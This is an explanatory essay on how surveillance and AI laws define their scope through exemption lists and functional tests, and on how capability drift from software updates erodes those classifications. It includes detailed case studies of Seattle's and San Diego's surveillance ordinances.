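# Exemption Lists and Functional Tests in AI Regulation: How Each Ages as Tools Gain AI Features

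## How a law decides which tools it covers

A law that regulates a technology must define which things it covers, which lawyers call its material scope. In laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and surveillance equipment, drafters usually set the scope with an exemption list, a functional test or a mix of the two. An exemption list names tools, uses or persons that the law does not cover, even if they fit its general definition. A functional test decides coverage by what a tool does, what its makers designed it to do or how people use it. An official then classifies each tool, often when a public body buys it. But vendors now add features by software update, so a classification that was correct at purchase can become wrong even if the hardware stays the same.

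A city might require its council to approve surveillance technology but exempt security cameras fixed to public buildings. For two years, a guard uses these cameras to replay footage after break-ins. Then the manufacturer updates the software so that the guard can type a description of a person and get every clip, from any camera, that shows someone like that. The city has bought nothing new, so no department has asked the council for approval. A list that exempts tools by type alone still exempts the cameras, because they are still security cameras fixed to public buildings. But they can now be used to follow a person across town, which is the kind of use the council wanted to review.

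Products that change like this are already on the market. SecurityInformed reports that Verkada, which sells cloud-connected security cameras, has offered customers a trial version of a tool that searches their footage for people and vehicles in everyday language. Flock Safety (2025), which sells automated licence plate readers to American police, announced that all its plate readers already in the field could soon record video too, through an optional cloud update. Its chief strategy officer said customers "don't have to do a thing or pay a thing". Police have also used Flock's cameras to look for people, with searches such as "person on skateboard", at least hundreds of times according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company said it would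 add another tool for searching records and images in natural language. Verkada's cameras are a closer example of a device escaping regulation through an exemption. Flock's updates show only how much an installed device can change, because Berkeley and Oakland, in California, both name plate readers as surveillance technology.

### The basic terms, mostly from one ordinance

A single section of Berkeley's municipal code contains most of the devices open to a drafter. The City of Berkeley defines surveillance technology by a functional test: an electronic device or similar tool "used, designed, or primarily intended to collect" audio, visual, location, biometric or similar information that someone could associate with an individual or group. An exemption list of ten entries follows. It takes out routine office hardware, municipal databases, medical equipment and, at item (i), stationary security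 cameras fixed to city property. (Seattle's surveillance ordinance likewise exempts certain police cameras by name.)

A capability test is a functional test that depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Berkeley's definition contains one, since its examples of covered technology include video cameras that record and "can remotely transmit or can be remotely accessed". *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition* (Wood, 2026) describes new cameras that come with facial recognition, which a police representative said the department does not plan to use. A capability test would cover those cameras from delivery, while a test of use would cover them only once an officer switched the feature on, which someone outside the department would then have to discover.

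When a capability is hard to measure, a drafter may use a proxy threshold, a measurable number that stands in for the capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 operations of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that any such number is imperfect because it draws a sharp line, while most risks vary continuously. The report also notes that thresholds often work as exemptions. US labour law, for instance, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. The report recommends thresholds that regulators can easily update.

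A conditional exemption ends when the tool does something specified. All ten of Berkeley's exemptions are conditional, because they hold "unless" the device has acquired, or become, a surveillance technology as the code defines it. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) has the same clause and adds a narrower one for phones. A city phone with built-in face recognition stays exempt as long as the feature is used only to authenticate the user. If an employee used the same feature to identify a stranger, the exemption would lapse even though the phone had not changed.

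Berkeley's condition is hard to apply. A networked camera on a city building records video and allows remote access, so it matches one of the code's examples of surveillance technology as soon as it is installed. Read literally, the "unless" clause therefore cancels the exemption for almost every modern security camera. A more generous reading would apply the clause only to functions that security cameras do not ordinarily have, but the code does not define those functions. Adding face recognition would surely count, because the definition names facial recognition software, but it is less clear whether adding a search by clothing would.

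Capability drift is a change in what a tool can do after officials have classified it under a law. A re-review trigger is an event, such as a new feature or a new use, that obliges someone to classify or approve the tool again. Berkeley's clause changes the legal status of a modified camera, but it does not by itself require anyone to check the camera. The city manager's annual report covers the city's surveillance technologies, so it would not include a device that staff still regard as exempt. Re-reviews take staff time, which Oakland's council had in mind when it wrote that departments "should not have to return repeatedly" once it has approved a use policy for a tool.

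### What makes a legal definition a good one

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not pose the risk it aims at, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates both with an old classroom rule, "no vehicles in the park". If the rule's purpose is to keep the park quiet, clean and safe, it would still ban an imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise, emits nothing and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. It might permit a noisy, polluting "hover car" that flies above the park instead of driving through it. A council could avoid both errors by writing the purpose into the rule and forbidding disturbances, but visitors would then have to guess what counts as a disturbance.

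*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US legal principles. The definition must not be over-inclusive, because of the principle of proportionality, or under-inclusive, because the law would then be ineffective. Under the EU principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine against vague statutes, it must be precise enough to settle whether a case falls inside it, and understandable to people without expert knowledge. As a matter of good legislative practice, it should also be practicable, meaning that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

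Schuett argues that no existing definition of "AI" meets the requirements. A definition based on achieving goals covers game-playing programs, which don't need regulation, but excludes a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, which does need it. He proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define the law's scope by technique (how developers made the system), application (what people use it for) and capability (what it can do). The table gives his verdicts, where "yes" means that kind of definition meets the requirement.

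| Requirement | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett concedes that such grades are subjective. Because every approach fails at least one criterion, he recommends combining elements, as in a regulation covering facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Combining elements reduces over-inclusion but probably worsens under-inclusion, the criterion every approach fails, since each added condition removes systems from the scope. His sample regulation would not cover a police force whose vendor trained the same product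 by another method.

The last row bears most directly on how laws age, and capability does best on it. Schuett takes the definition "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement" from European data protection guidance. That wording can keep its meaning for decades, but a recruitment program may lack the ability when an employer buys it and have it a year later. The program's original classification is then out of date, even though the definition is not. Schuett's criteria apply to the wording of a law, so they cover the ageing of definitions but not of classifications.

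Few legislators have defined general-purpose AI by its capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 52 definitions of general-purpose AI and its sub-classes, and most of them describe what a model produces rather than what it can do. Of the legal and policy instruments in the sample, 58 percent regulate such AI without defining it. Singapore's framework uses type of output to decide what it covers, so it includes a small tool that generates text or images but excludes a far more general model that generates no content.

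### What rules and standards cost

Drafters have an economic reason to choose lists, which *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains. A rule fixes the content of the law before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves a court or official to supply the content afterwards. A rule takes more work to create, because someone has to investigate and decide all the cases in advance. It is then easier to apply than a standard, which requires each driver to predict what a court would decide and each court to work it out again.

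Whether a rule or a standard takes less work overall depends on how often the law will be applied. Let D be the extra staff hours needed to write a rule, s the hours saved each time someone applies it, and n the number of applications. The rule takes less work when n × s is greater than D. As an invented example, a detailed list that takes 200 more staff hours to write than a general standard, and saves four hours on each tool, breaks even at the fiftieth tool. A list can also improve compliance, because people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires, and a clerk can see at once that a printer is on the list of exempt office hardware.

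An exemption list is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but a functional test need not be a standard. Some functional tests are easy to apply, such as whether a camera allows remote access. Others require a judgement about future conduct, such as the requirement in Berkeley's code that office equipment "will not be used for any surveillance functions". Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law is. A long, careful list can fit its purpose better on the day of adoption than a crude standard does. Some of the over- and under-inclusion that critics attribute to rules comes from their simplicity.

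Technological change shortens the time a rule has to recover its drafting cost. If the city in the example classifies 20 tools a year, its list breaks even after two and a half years, so it never breaks even if new features force a full rewrite every two years.

### How sound categories stop fitting

Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types. A new technology may need its own law, it may be unclear how existing law applies to it, existing rules may turn out over- or under-inclusive, or they may become obsolete because the facts that justified them no longer hold. She argues that when a rule fits poorly from the start, lawmakers often accepted the poor fit deliberately, to keep the rule clear or to reach a political compromise. Nobody chose a misfit that technology produces later, and it upsets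 the balance the lawmakers struck.

She draws on two philosophers to explain why better drafting will not prevent this. For H.L.A. Hart, a word like "vehicle" has a clear core and a vague edge, and a lawmaker can reduce the vagueness by stating whether bicycles count. Friedrich Waismann held that some vagueness can't be eliminated, because the world can always produce a case that no one had imagined. Exemption lists deal well with the vagueness Hart described, but the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because of the kind Waismann described. Congress wrote it to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape, and it has brought them nothing for the vast amount of copying later done over the internet.

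Functional wording has limits, which Bennett Moses illustrates with a rule that requires cars to have anti-lock brakes. A drafter can make the rule neutral between existing technologies by specifying a stopping distance on a wet road instead. But that would be unfair to a future car with weak brakes that protects people some other way, such as by bouncing off them harmlessly. A broader rule could forbid harmful collisions with stationary objects, but it is still written for a driver heading along a road. Only a duty to preserve human life would treat all future vehicles alike, and it would give a car maker almost no guidance. She concludes that neutrality has to come from the whole legal system, with agencies, courts and law reform bodies revising the rules as technology changes.

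*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and opposes most technology-specific legislation. It argues that new inventions provoke fear and then statutes, which become "bespoke but brittle rules" that protect incumbents. It prefers the general tools of the common law, the principles that judges develop case by case. Many lists are brittle, but judges usually apply common-law principles only after someone has been harmed and sued, and a person tracked by a camera network may never find out. On Kaplow's account, this approach also requires the full work of judgement in every case.

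### Designing around the boundary

Drift can happen without anyone thinking about the law. In other cases a firm studies the boundary and redesigns its product, or the description of the product, to fall outside. The legal theorist Leo Katz named this "avoision", from avoidance and evasion. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, defeats its intent and pays better than compliance. They sort it by the part of the law it exploits:

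- Firms can escape a law's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain similar plants that were not, technically, genetically modified.
- They can claim an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
- They can move into a lighter category. Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a "light truck" and so escaped the stricter environmental requirements for passenger cars.

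Yew and colleagues expect firms to use "human veneers" to avoid the AI Act. The Act covers machine-based systems with some degree of autonomy, so a firm might have a person formally accept or reject each recommendation and then argue that the system has no autonomy. This may barely reduce the risk, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. Firms have a financial incentive to try it, since estimates they cite put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems, and open violation can bring fines of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. However, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act so far, so their evidence about AI is mostly analogy.

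Copyright law's longer record gives an idea of how slowly the correction comes. Burk (2014) recounts in *Inventing Around Copyright* that an appeals court held the file-sharing service Napster liable in 2001 largely because it kept a central index of files. Its successors Grokster and KaZaA had no central index. The US Supreme Court closed this gap in 2005 by creating a new ground of liability, inducement, which did not depend on an index. The television service Aereo later gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna so that every transmission would count as private. An appeals court accepted the design, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 2014.

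Courts can close particular gaps in this way, but *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Sandroni and Katz, 2023) proves formally that every reasonable legal system remains open to lawful, undisguised schemes of this kind, and that rules against evasion can have only limited success. Such rules help even less against drift. A clause that penalises designs made to escape review will not apply to a vendor that added a search box because its customers wanted one.

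### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a city has 100 tools and exempts 30 of them by list, all correctly on the first day. Each year, 10% of the exempt tools that have not yet changed gain a feature that the city should review. If the ordinance stays the same, the list wrongly exempts 30 × (1 − 0.9^t) tools after t years. That is 3 tools after one year, 5.7 after two and about 12.3 after five, or roughly two in five of the exemptions.

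Suppose the city instead applies a functional test to all 100 tools every year, and staff get 5% of the answers wrong. They misclassify about 5 tools each year, including some harmless ones that they then subject to unnecessary review. These errors don't accumulate, because staff retest every tool each year. The list makes fewer errors than the test in the first year and more from late in the second. But the test requires 100 checks a year, or 500 over five years, while the list requires none.

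If staff apply the functional test only at purchase, the city pays for one round of reviews and then loses the benefit. The city starts with about 5 errors, and the tools that staff correctly placed outside the law keep gaining AI features, just as listed tools do.

The result depends heavily on the rate of change. At 2% a year instead of 10%, the list would miss fewer than 3 tools after five years, making fewer errors than the annual test without requiring any reviews. At 10%, the city might do better to keep the list and recheck only the 30 exempt tools each year. That would leave about 1.5 errors at the same error rate, provided the other 70 tools stay correctly covered. A trigger would require even fewer reviews. If vendors reported every relevant new feature, the city would review about 3 tools in the first year and fewer after that, but it would miss whatever vendors failed to report.

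Laws of this kind can therefore differ in how they draw the boundary and in when someone has to apply it again. In the example, how the city draws the boundary determines how many tools it misclassifies on the first day, and when it has to review them determines whether that number grows.

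## Seattle: police cameras exempt by name

Seattle's surveillance ordinance exempts body-worn police cameras and cameras installed in or on police vehicles by name. The council first wrote both exemptions in 2013, and AI companies have since found new uses for the footage. The police needed a council vote to use the cameras in every patrol car to read licence plates. They also hired a company to analyse the audio from body-worn cameras with AI, a trial that lasted about two years and ended after press coverage and a union complaint. The two exemptions are equally broad, so the difference in treatment comes from another part of the law.

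### From equipment to software

Seattle's *Ordinance 124142* (2013), which the City Council passed 9–0, followed complaints about the city's acquisition of drones and its installation of video cameras downtown and along the waterfront. It required departments to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance equipment, and approval of a protocol for using it before installing it. The definition was a capability test that covered equipment "capable of capturing or recording data" that might pick up people's activities, deliberately or inadvertently, on public or private property.

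Such a broad test would have covered almost every camera the city owned, so the council excluded handheld and body-worn devices, cameras in or on police vehicles, traffic cameras, cameras at the entrances to city buildings, and cameras guarding infrastructure such as reservoirs. It also exempted temporary equipment used in certain criminal investigations, a change that Westside Seattle traces to a recommendation from the police. The ordinance exempted in-car cameras from its new rules on storing footage, even though its preamble cites the City Auditor's recommendations on how the police handled in-car video as a reason for those rules.

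In 2016 the public learned that the police had acquired Geofeedia and Babel Street, two software tools for monitoring social media. The 2013 law covered only equipment. In *Ordinance 125376* (2017), the Seattle City Council called that law "inadequate to address new and ever-evolving surveillance technologies" and replaced it. The new law covers any electronic device, software program or hosted software "designed or primarily intended to be used for the purpose of surveillance". It defines surveillance as observing or analysing the movements, behaviour or actions of identifiable individuals in a way that is reasonably likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech, racial equity or social justice.

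This definition is wider than the old one because it includes software, but narrower because it depends on purpose. A device that could record people now qualifies only if someone designed it for surveillance or mainly intends to use it that way.

The council also changed the legal status of police cameras. Under the 2013 text, a body-worn device was not surveillance equipment. Under the 2017 text, body-worn and in-car cameras "constitute surveillance technology" but are exempt from the ordinance's requirements. Four other exemptions in the same list carry conditions. Traffic cameras are exempt if they are there "solely" to record violations, and the same word limits the exemptions for security cameras on city property and cameras protecting infrastructure. Technology for monitoring staff is exempt if it monitors "only" city employees. A department would therefore lose the infrastructure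 exemption if it used a reservoir camera to follow a particular walker. The two exemptions for police cameras have no such condition, so they still apply if the cameras gain new functions or are put to new uses.

### Why the council may have exempted police cameras

Neither ordinance explains these two exemptions, but the city may have seen the cameras mainly as a way to monitor the police. If so, there was less reason to cover them in a law meant to protect the public from surveillance. In 2017 the council voted 6–2 to go ahead with body-worn cameras. Seattle Weekly quotes Tim Burgess, a council member who voted in favour, calling them "another step toward greater transparency and accountability of police". In its manual, the Seattle Police Department (2020) gives a similar purpose for both body-worn and in-car video.

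The council may also have thought that other rules already regulated police cameras well enough. The City of Seattle's *Public Safety Information* lists separate sections of the police manual for in-car and body-worn video. The Washington State Legislature's *Use of Body Worn Cameras* requires police agencies that use body cameras to adopt policies for them, including when officers turn them on and off. But this can't be the whole explanation, because licence plate readers also have their own section of the police manual, and the council did not exempt them.

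The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington argued in 2017 that the council should wait until the state had changed its public records law. It warned that body cameras would create a "massive trove of publicly available location data", open to the federal government and others. Both sides were arguing about recording, but the case for accountability also depends on how the footage is used. It is strongest when supervisors and courts look at footage of particular incidents, and weakens when software can go through every recording. In VentureBeat's *The perils of AI analytics for police body cameras*, Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that such footage also contains everything said by the person an officer meets, and perhaps conversations nearby. Keyes thought that analysing it would bring the old fear of officers as "moving surveillance cameras" closer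 to reality.

### How the city classifies a tool

Seattle Information Technology, the city's technology department, decides whether the ordinance covers a tool. It describes the procedure in its quarterly reports to the council, most recently in Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026). Before staff acquire new technology that is not already standard in the city, they submit a Privacy and Surveillance Assessment. A reviewer then completes a form:

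1. The reviewer asks whether the technology's "primary purpose" is to observe or analyse identifiable people in a way likely to raise the concerns named in the ordinance. If the answer is no, the reviewer marks the remaining questions as not applicable.
2. The reviewer checks nine exclusions. These are data that people knowingly and voluntarily provide, data collected after a clear opt-out notice, everyday office use, body-worn cameras, police vehicle cameras, cameras solely for traffic violations, cameras solely for security on city property, cameras solely for protecting infrastructure, and technology that monitors only city employees.
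3. The reviewer considers four inclusion criteria. They ask whether the technology affects disadvantaged groups disproportionately, whether outside bodies are likely to receive personal data for their own purposes, whether it collects personally identifiable data (even if someone later obscures it), and whether it raises reasonable concerns about civil liberties or equity.
4. If the tool is surveillance technology and no exclusion applies, the reviewer checks whether the council has already approved a Surveillance Impact Report that covers it. If not, the department must write one and obtain the council's approval by ordinance.

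The first question decides most cases. The form words it slightly more narrowly than the 2017 ordinance, under which a tool could also qualify by its design. In Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025), the reviewer answered no for OffenderWatch, a database that police use to keep current information on the status and location of registered sex offenders. That answer is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers analysing the movements of identifiable individuals, unless the reviewer thought that keeping a register raised no serious concern.

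A Surveillance Impact Report requires much more work than the form. Under the 2017 ordinance, the department must describe the technology's purpose, costs and likely effects on civil rights, and set rules for using, storing and sharing the data. It must also describe "reasonably foreseeable surveillance capabilities" beyond the proposed use, which makes staff think about capability drift before they buy the technology. The department then holds at least one public meeting before it asks for the council's approval.

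Once a technology is approved, the department needs a new ordinance for any material change to the report, such as a change in the purpose or manner of use. The department must also update the report if an upgrade materially changes what the technology can do, though routine patches do not count. If an urgent security patch also adds surveillance functions, the department may install it but must leave those functions unused until the Seattle City Council approves them, unless the chief technology officer finds that using them is unavoidable.

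But the upgrade rule covers only technology "previously approved" under the ordinance. Body-worn cameras are exempt and never needed an impact report, so there is no report to update when their software changes.

The 2017 wording has another gap. It defines surveillance as observing or analysing people, but "surveillance capability" as the ability to collect, capture, transmit or record data. Software that searches existing footage adds analysis but none of those four abilities, so the upgrade rule, read literally, might not apply to it even on an approved camera. The rule about changes in purpose or manner of use would probably still apply. The technology department's policy also defines a material change more broadly, as new capabilities and uses that the approved report does not include.

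### Truleo and body-camera audio

In 2021 the Seattle police began a trial of software from the Chicago company Truleo that analyses audio from body-worn cameras. According to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023), police departments that sign up submit recordings from all their officers every day. The software transcribes them, picks out good and bad interactions and sends reports to supervisors. It labels recordings a "risk" if they contain certain words, such as "dead", according to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023).

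The cameras did not change, since all the analysis happened in the company's software. The city could have classified that software, Truleo, in at least three ways: as part of the body-worn cameras, which are exempt; as hosted software for analysing the behaviour of identifiable people, a category the council had added to the law in 2017; or as technology that monitors only city employees, which is also exempt.

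Whether the employee exemption applies depends on which of the company's descriptions of its software one accepts. Anthony Tassone, Truleo's chief executive, told VentureBeat that "we analyze the conversation between the officer and the public". In Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023), he said the software separates officers' voices from civilians' and concentrates on the officers. The exemption does not apply under the first description. It might apply under the second, although the software still has to process a civilian's voice to set it aside.

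Open Vallejo and Carter, in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, both describe the trial in detail, but neither reports a ruling under the ordinance. The council refused a request to fund the program, but the police then paid for it from a discretionary fund. Under the ordinance, a department needs the council's permission to acquire covered technology, whatever money it uses. If the police regarded Truleo as exempt, the council's refusal affected only the budget.

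On 15 January 2023 the department renewed the contract for two years at $400,000. Axios mentioned Seattle in an article about Truleo on 30 January, and the technology news site GeekWire published a story about the Seattle trial on 3 February. The department cancelled the contract on 7 February. Its head of analytics told Axios that it did so "in light of reactions" to the two articles. The department later told Carter that it cancelled because of labour concerns and an apparent lack of interest from the council. By March it had not recovered the $220,500 it had spent.

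The police union probably had more influence than the privacy campaigners. Its president, Mike Solan, said the department had been "spying on their employees" and should have negotiated the software as a change in working conditions. The ACLU of Washington objected on behalf of the public, whose conversations the cameras also record. Labour law gave the union a forum for its complaint, but people recorded by officers had no comparable forum unless the surveillance ordinance applied.

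The case also shows why the council might have wanted to review the software before the trial. On 23 January, two weeks before the cancellation, a body-worn camera recorded the union's vice president joking on the phone with Solan about a young woman whom a police car had killed. Open Vallejo points out that Truleo's software might have flagged the recording to supervisors. The ACLU, which had criticised the software, also called the cancellation troubling. In November 2023 the council set aside $250,000 for the police to use Truleo, but WGLT (2024) reports that the department had not gone back to the company by September 2024. An impact report would have required the police to explain publicly, before the trial began, the software's possible benefits for accountability and its risks to privacy.

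### The Axon App and other AI tools

In 2026 the technology department ruled explicitly on software connected to body-worn cameras. The department wanted an app that would give city devices access to a platform the police use, run by the camera maker Axon. The reviewer found that the app met the definition of surveillance technology, collected personally identifiable data and raised reasonable concerns about civil liberties. But the app needed no impact report, because the reviewer applied the exclusion for "body-worn cameras".

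This ruling extends the exemption from cameras to an app that works with them. That may be sensible for a program that only displays footage, since the camera exemption would be of little use if each viewing program needed an ordinance. The reviewer also recorded that the app had no features beyond those of the desktop version. But if the desktop version is exempt on the same ground, the comparison does not limit what the app can do later, because Axon could add AI functions to both versions and they would still match.

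Other quarterly reports contain rulings on general AI tools. The second-quarter report for 2025 includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office programs. Seattle Information Technology's *Q4 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* includes the pilot of Darwin, a system for supervising how staff use generative AI. The second-quarter report for 2026 includes Pocketalk, an AI translation app that the city's community response department requested.

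| Tool | Function | Ruling | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Drafts documents and analyses data | Outside the law | Does not meet the definition |
| Darwin | Monitors and controls staff use of AI | Exempt | Office use; monitors only city employees |
| Pocketalk | Translates speech and images | Outside the law | Does not meet the definition |
| Axon App | Gives devices access to Axon's platform | Exempt | Body-worn cameras |

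None of these four tools required a council vote. The rulings on Copilot and Pocketalk are easy to defend, because few people would call a writing assistant or a translator surveillance technology. However, Copilot can draw on a user's Microsoft files, and an employee could ask it to summarise everything in them about a named resident, though its primary purpose would still be office work. Each ruling is "subject to change based on new information", but the form does not make anyone responsible for supplying that information when a vendor adds a feature.

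Software that writes police reports is a harder case for the exemption, because products such as Axon's Draft One work from body-camera audio. In an April 2025 letter to the police about such software, the Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025), which investigates complaints against officers, cited concerns about bias, transparency and the possible loss of officers' own memories of events. According to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025), a 2023 city policy already required staff to disclose their use of generative AI and to use only approved platforms. But the police had no guidance of their own, so officers had to work out how the city policy applied to them. The city policy applies based on what the software does, and it has no exemption for products that use body-camera footage.

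### Licence plate reading in patrol cars

In-car cameras were treated differently because plate readers had already been reviewed under the ordinance. The council approved an impact report on the police department's readers in April 2021. The ordinance's definition of surveillance also mentions people who can be identified from licence plate data, so the department could hardly argue that plate reading fell outside the law.

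The police then wanted to extend plate reading to the whole fleet, using the high-definition Axon Fleet 3 video cameras in its vehicles. The software reads plates, records the make and model of each vehicle, and compares the plate with lists of stolen vehicles and wanted or missing people. Officers must check that the software has read the plate correctly and ask a dispatcher to confirm the match before they act. The cameras were exempt as hardware, but the expansion changed how the police would use an approved technology, so it required a new ordinance, which the council passed on 18 June 2024. By 15 October, the function was on 360 vehicles, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025).

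So the existing impact report on plate readers provided a protection that the exemption list could not. That protection depends on the council having already reviewed the same function in another device. If a vendor updated the same in-car cameras to search for people by their clothing, and no approved impact report covered that function, staff would have no report to amend. They would have to decide whether the search was new software or a feature of an exempt camera, and the Axon App ruling suggests that they might choose the exemption.

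A material update also gets a lighter review than a new technology. A Community Surveillance Working Group assesses how a new technology affects privacy and civil liberties, but the ordinance does not require another assessment for a material update, even one as large as putting plate readers on 360 vehicles. By September 2025 the council had passed five such updates, all for the police. They covered infrared video from helicopters, plate readers, tracking devices, street cameras and the software for a real-time crime centre, which combines camera feeds, emergency calls and officers' locations on one screen. The updates for street cameras and the crime centre came 11 months after the original approvals. The council approved the planned expansion of the cameras despite concerns from the city's Office for Civil Rights and its Community Police Commission. A re-review trigger requires elected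 members to decide in public, but it does not make them more likely to refuse.

In early 2026, as the Washington legislature considered a bill to regulate plate readers, a Seattle council member and the city's chief lobbyist asked for a new exemption covering the police department's entire existing program, Krieg reports in *Seattle Lobbied Olympia For Huge Exemption For Seattle Police*. Krieg is openly critical of plate readers, but the request fits the pattern of 2013. Officials who already use a technology have a reason to ask that a new law exempt it by name.

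### How many tools reach the council

Few of the city's technologies go through the full review. In the second quarter of 2026, the privacy office received 105 requests, 104 of them relevant, and only one required a new impact report. The fire department had requested drones that send live video to the commander at an incident, and said it would not record the video or use it to identify anyone. Because they required a new report, the drones needed a public meeting and a council vote. The app for Axon's platform needed neither, although the reviewer found that it collects personally identifiable data. A test based only on privacy risk would probably have ranked the app as riskier than the drones.

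Seattle Information Technology's report lists 13 other surveillance technologies for the quarter. Eleven fell under impact reports that the council had already approved, and two were exempt. The department gives the total as 13 in the summary but 14 in the body of the report. The figure of 14 would be correct if it included the fire department's drones.

Seven of those 11 tools fall under one impact report, which covers software and equipment for extracting data from phones and computers. One of the seven is a password and decryption kit that the reviewer described as similar to tools already approved. Another of the 11 is a body wire for undercover work that also has a camera. The reviewer accepted it by combining the approved report on audio recorders with the one on cameras. The reviewer can thus add tools to an approved category by analogy, without another vote, although each addition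 appears in a public list that the council can challenge.

The office received 57 requests in the second quarter of 2025 and 67 in the third, the latter figure from Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Third Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025). None required a new impact report. Across these two quarters and the second quarter of 2026, 229 requests led to one new impact report. Most requests have nothing to do with surveillance, such as those for software that tracks the city's bonds or reads the logs of electronic locks on gun safes, so the low rate does not show that the law is failing.

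Some of the exemptions are more doubtful. In 2025 the parks department acquired FlashCAM, a motion-triggered camera that sets off a strobe light and plays a recorded warning to deter vandals. The reviewer exempted it because people would see a clear opt-out notice, but a person walking past can opt out only by avoiding the place. Verkada Guest, the other exempt tool with a camera that year, signs visitors in at police headquarters. The exemption fits better there because visitors enter their own details.

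The city's master list of surveillance technologies has also become shorter. It began with 28 technologies that departments were already using when the 2017 ordinance took effect. The council told departments to submit at least one a month from early 2018, which would have put all 28 before it by the middle of 2020, but the process finished only in 2024. In September of that year Seattle Information Technology, the city's technology department, removed 16 entries and left 12. It said that the city had stopped using some of the technologies and that staff had reorganised the list using a more current application of the criteria in the city's surveillance policy. It does not say how many entries it removed for each reason. The second reason means that coverage can shrink through interpretation, with no change in the ordinance or the tools. By September 2025 the list had grown to 14 with the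 addition of street cameras and the crime centre software.

After eight years of applying the law, the department's staff wrote in 2025 that they would welcome the chance to "reexamine and reimagine the surveillance ordinance", partly because of new forms of AI. They pointed to the ACLU's model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance, which they said had a clearer definition, clearer exemptions and a way to share compliance work among several bodies. Sharing the work might prevent another six-year backlog. Clearer exemptions would help less with police cameras, because "body-worn cameras" was already one of the clearest entries on Seattle's list. The council could instead make that exemption conditional, as it did for security cameras, or cover body-worn cameras outright, as San Diego did.

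## San Diego: a broad definition cut back by seventeen exemptions

San Diego's surveillance law grew out of a dispute over streetlights. In 2016 the city began installing "smart" streetlights to save energy and measure traffic. They also had cameras. The city had agreed to spend $30 million on the streetlights, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by PANA, a local advocacy group. In 2018 the police began using the footage to investigate crimes, without telling the public. After protests, the city turned the cameras off in 2020, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology*.

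A coalition of local groups then worked with the council on a law to prevent a repeat. The council adopted the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022, after a June vote that Voice of San Diego reported as 5–4. The June version already exempted police officers serving on federal task forces. The council has since amended the law twice, reducing what it covers each time.

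### A definition wide enough for Google Maps

San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) keeps the core of the definition. The definition covers any software or electronic device "used, designed, or primarily intended" to observe, collect, analyse or share information that someone could associate with an individual or group. Its examples include licence plate readers, drones and body-worn cameras, which Seattle exempts by name. It also covers what a tool produces, such as a recording or an analysis.

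The word "used" makes San Diego's definition much broader than Seattle's test, which depends on a tool's main purpose. City staff use Google Maps to process location information, and a newsletter program stores names and addresses, though surveillance isn't the main purpose of either tool. San Diego's definition also lacks Seattle's filter for civil liberties concerns.

Each covered tool needs an impact report and a use policy. The department must hold a public meeting in every council district where it will use the tool, then submit both documents to the Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel of experts and residents. The board advises the council, which decides. The 2022 law gave departments one year to take their existing tools through this process.

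By July 2023 the city had identified about 300 technologies, and none had completed the approval process. StateScoop reports that Chloe Madison, an adviser to Mayor Todd Gloria, told the council that 300 technologies and nine districts meant about 2,700 community meetings a year. That figure assumes that the city uses every tool in every district and never combines meetings. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* reports that the police now typically hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other locations, where an officer takes questions.

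Even by the estimate of the board's chair at the time, Ike Anyanetu, the city would have to review seven or eight technologies a month to finish by September 2026. The first two to win approval, a new generation of smart streetlights and a network of license plate readers, took nearly eight months of discussion, according to the San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023). Such a broad definition also weakens the law's protection, because newsletter software goes into the same review queue as drones.

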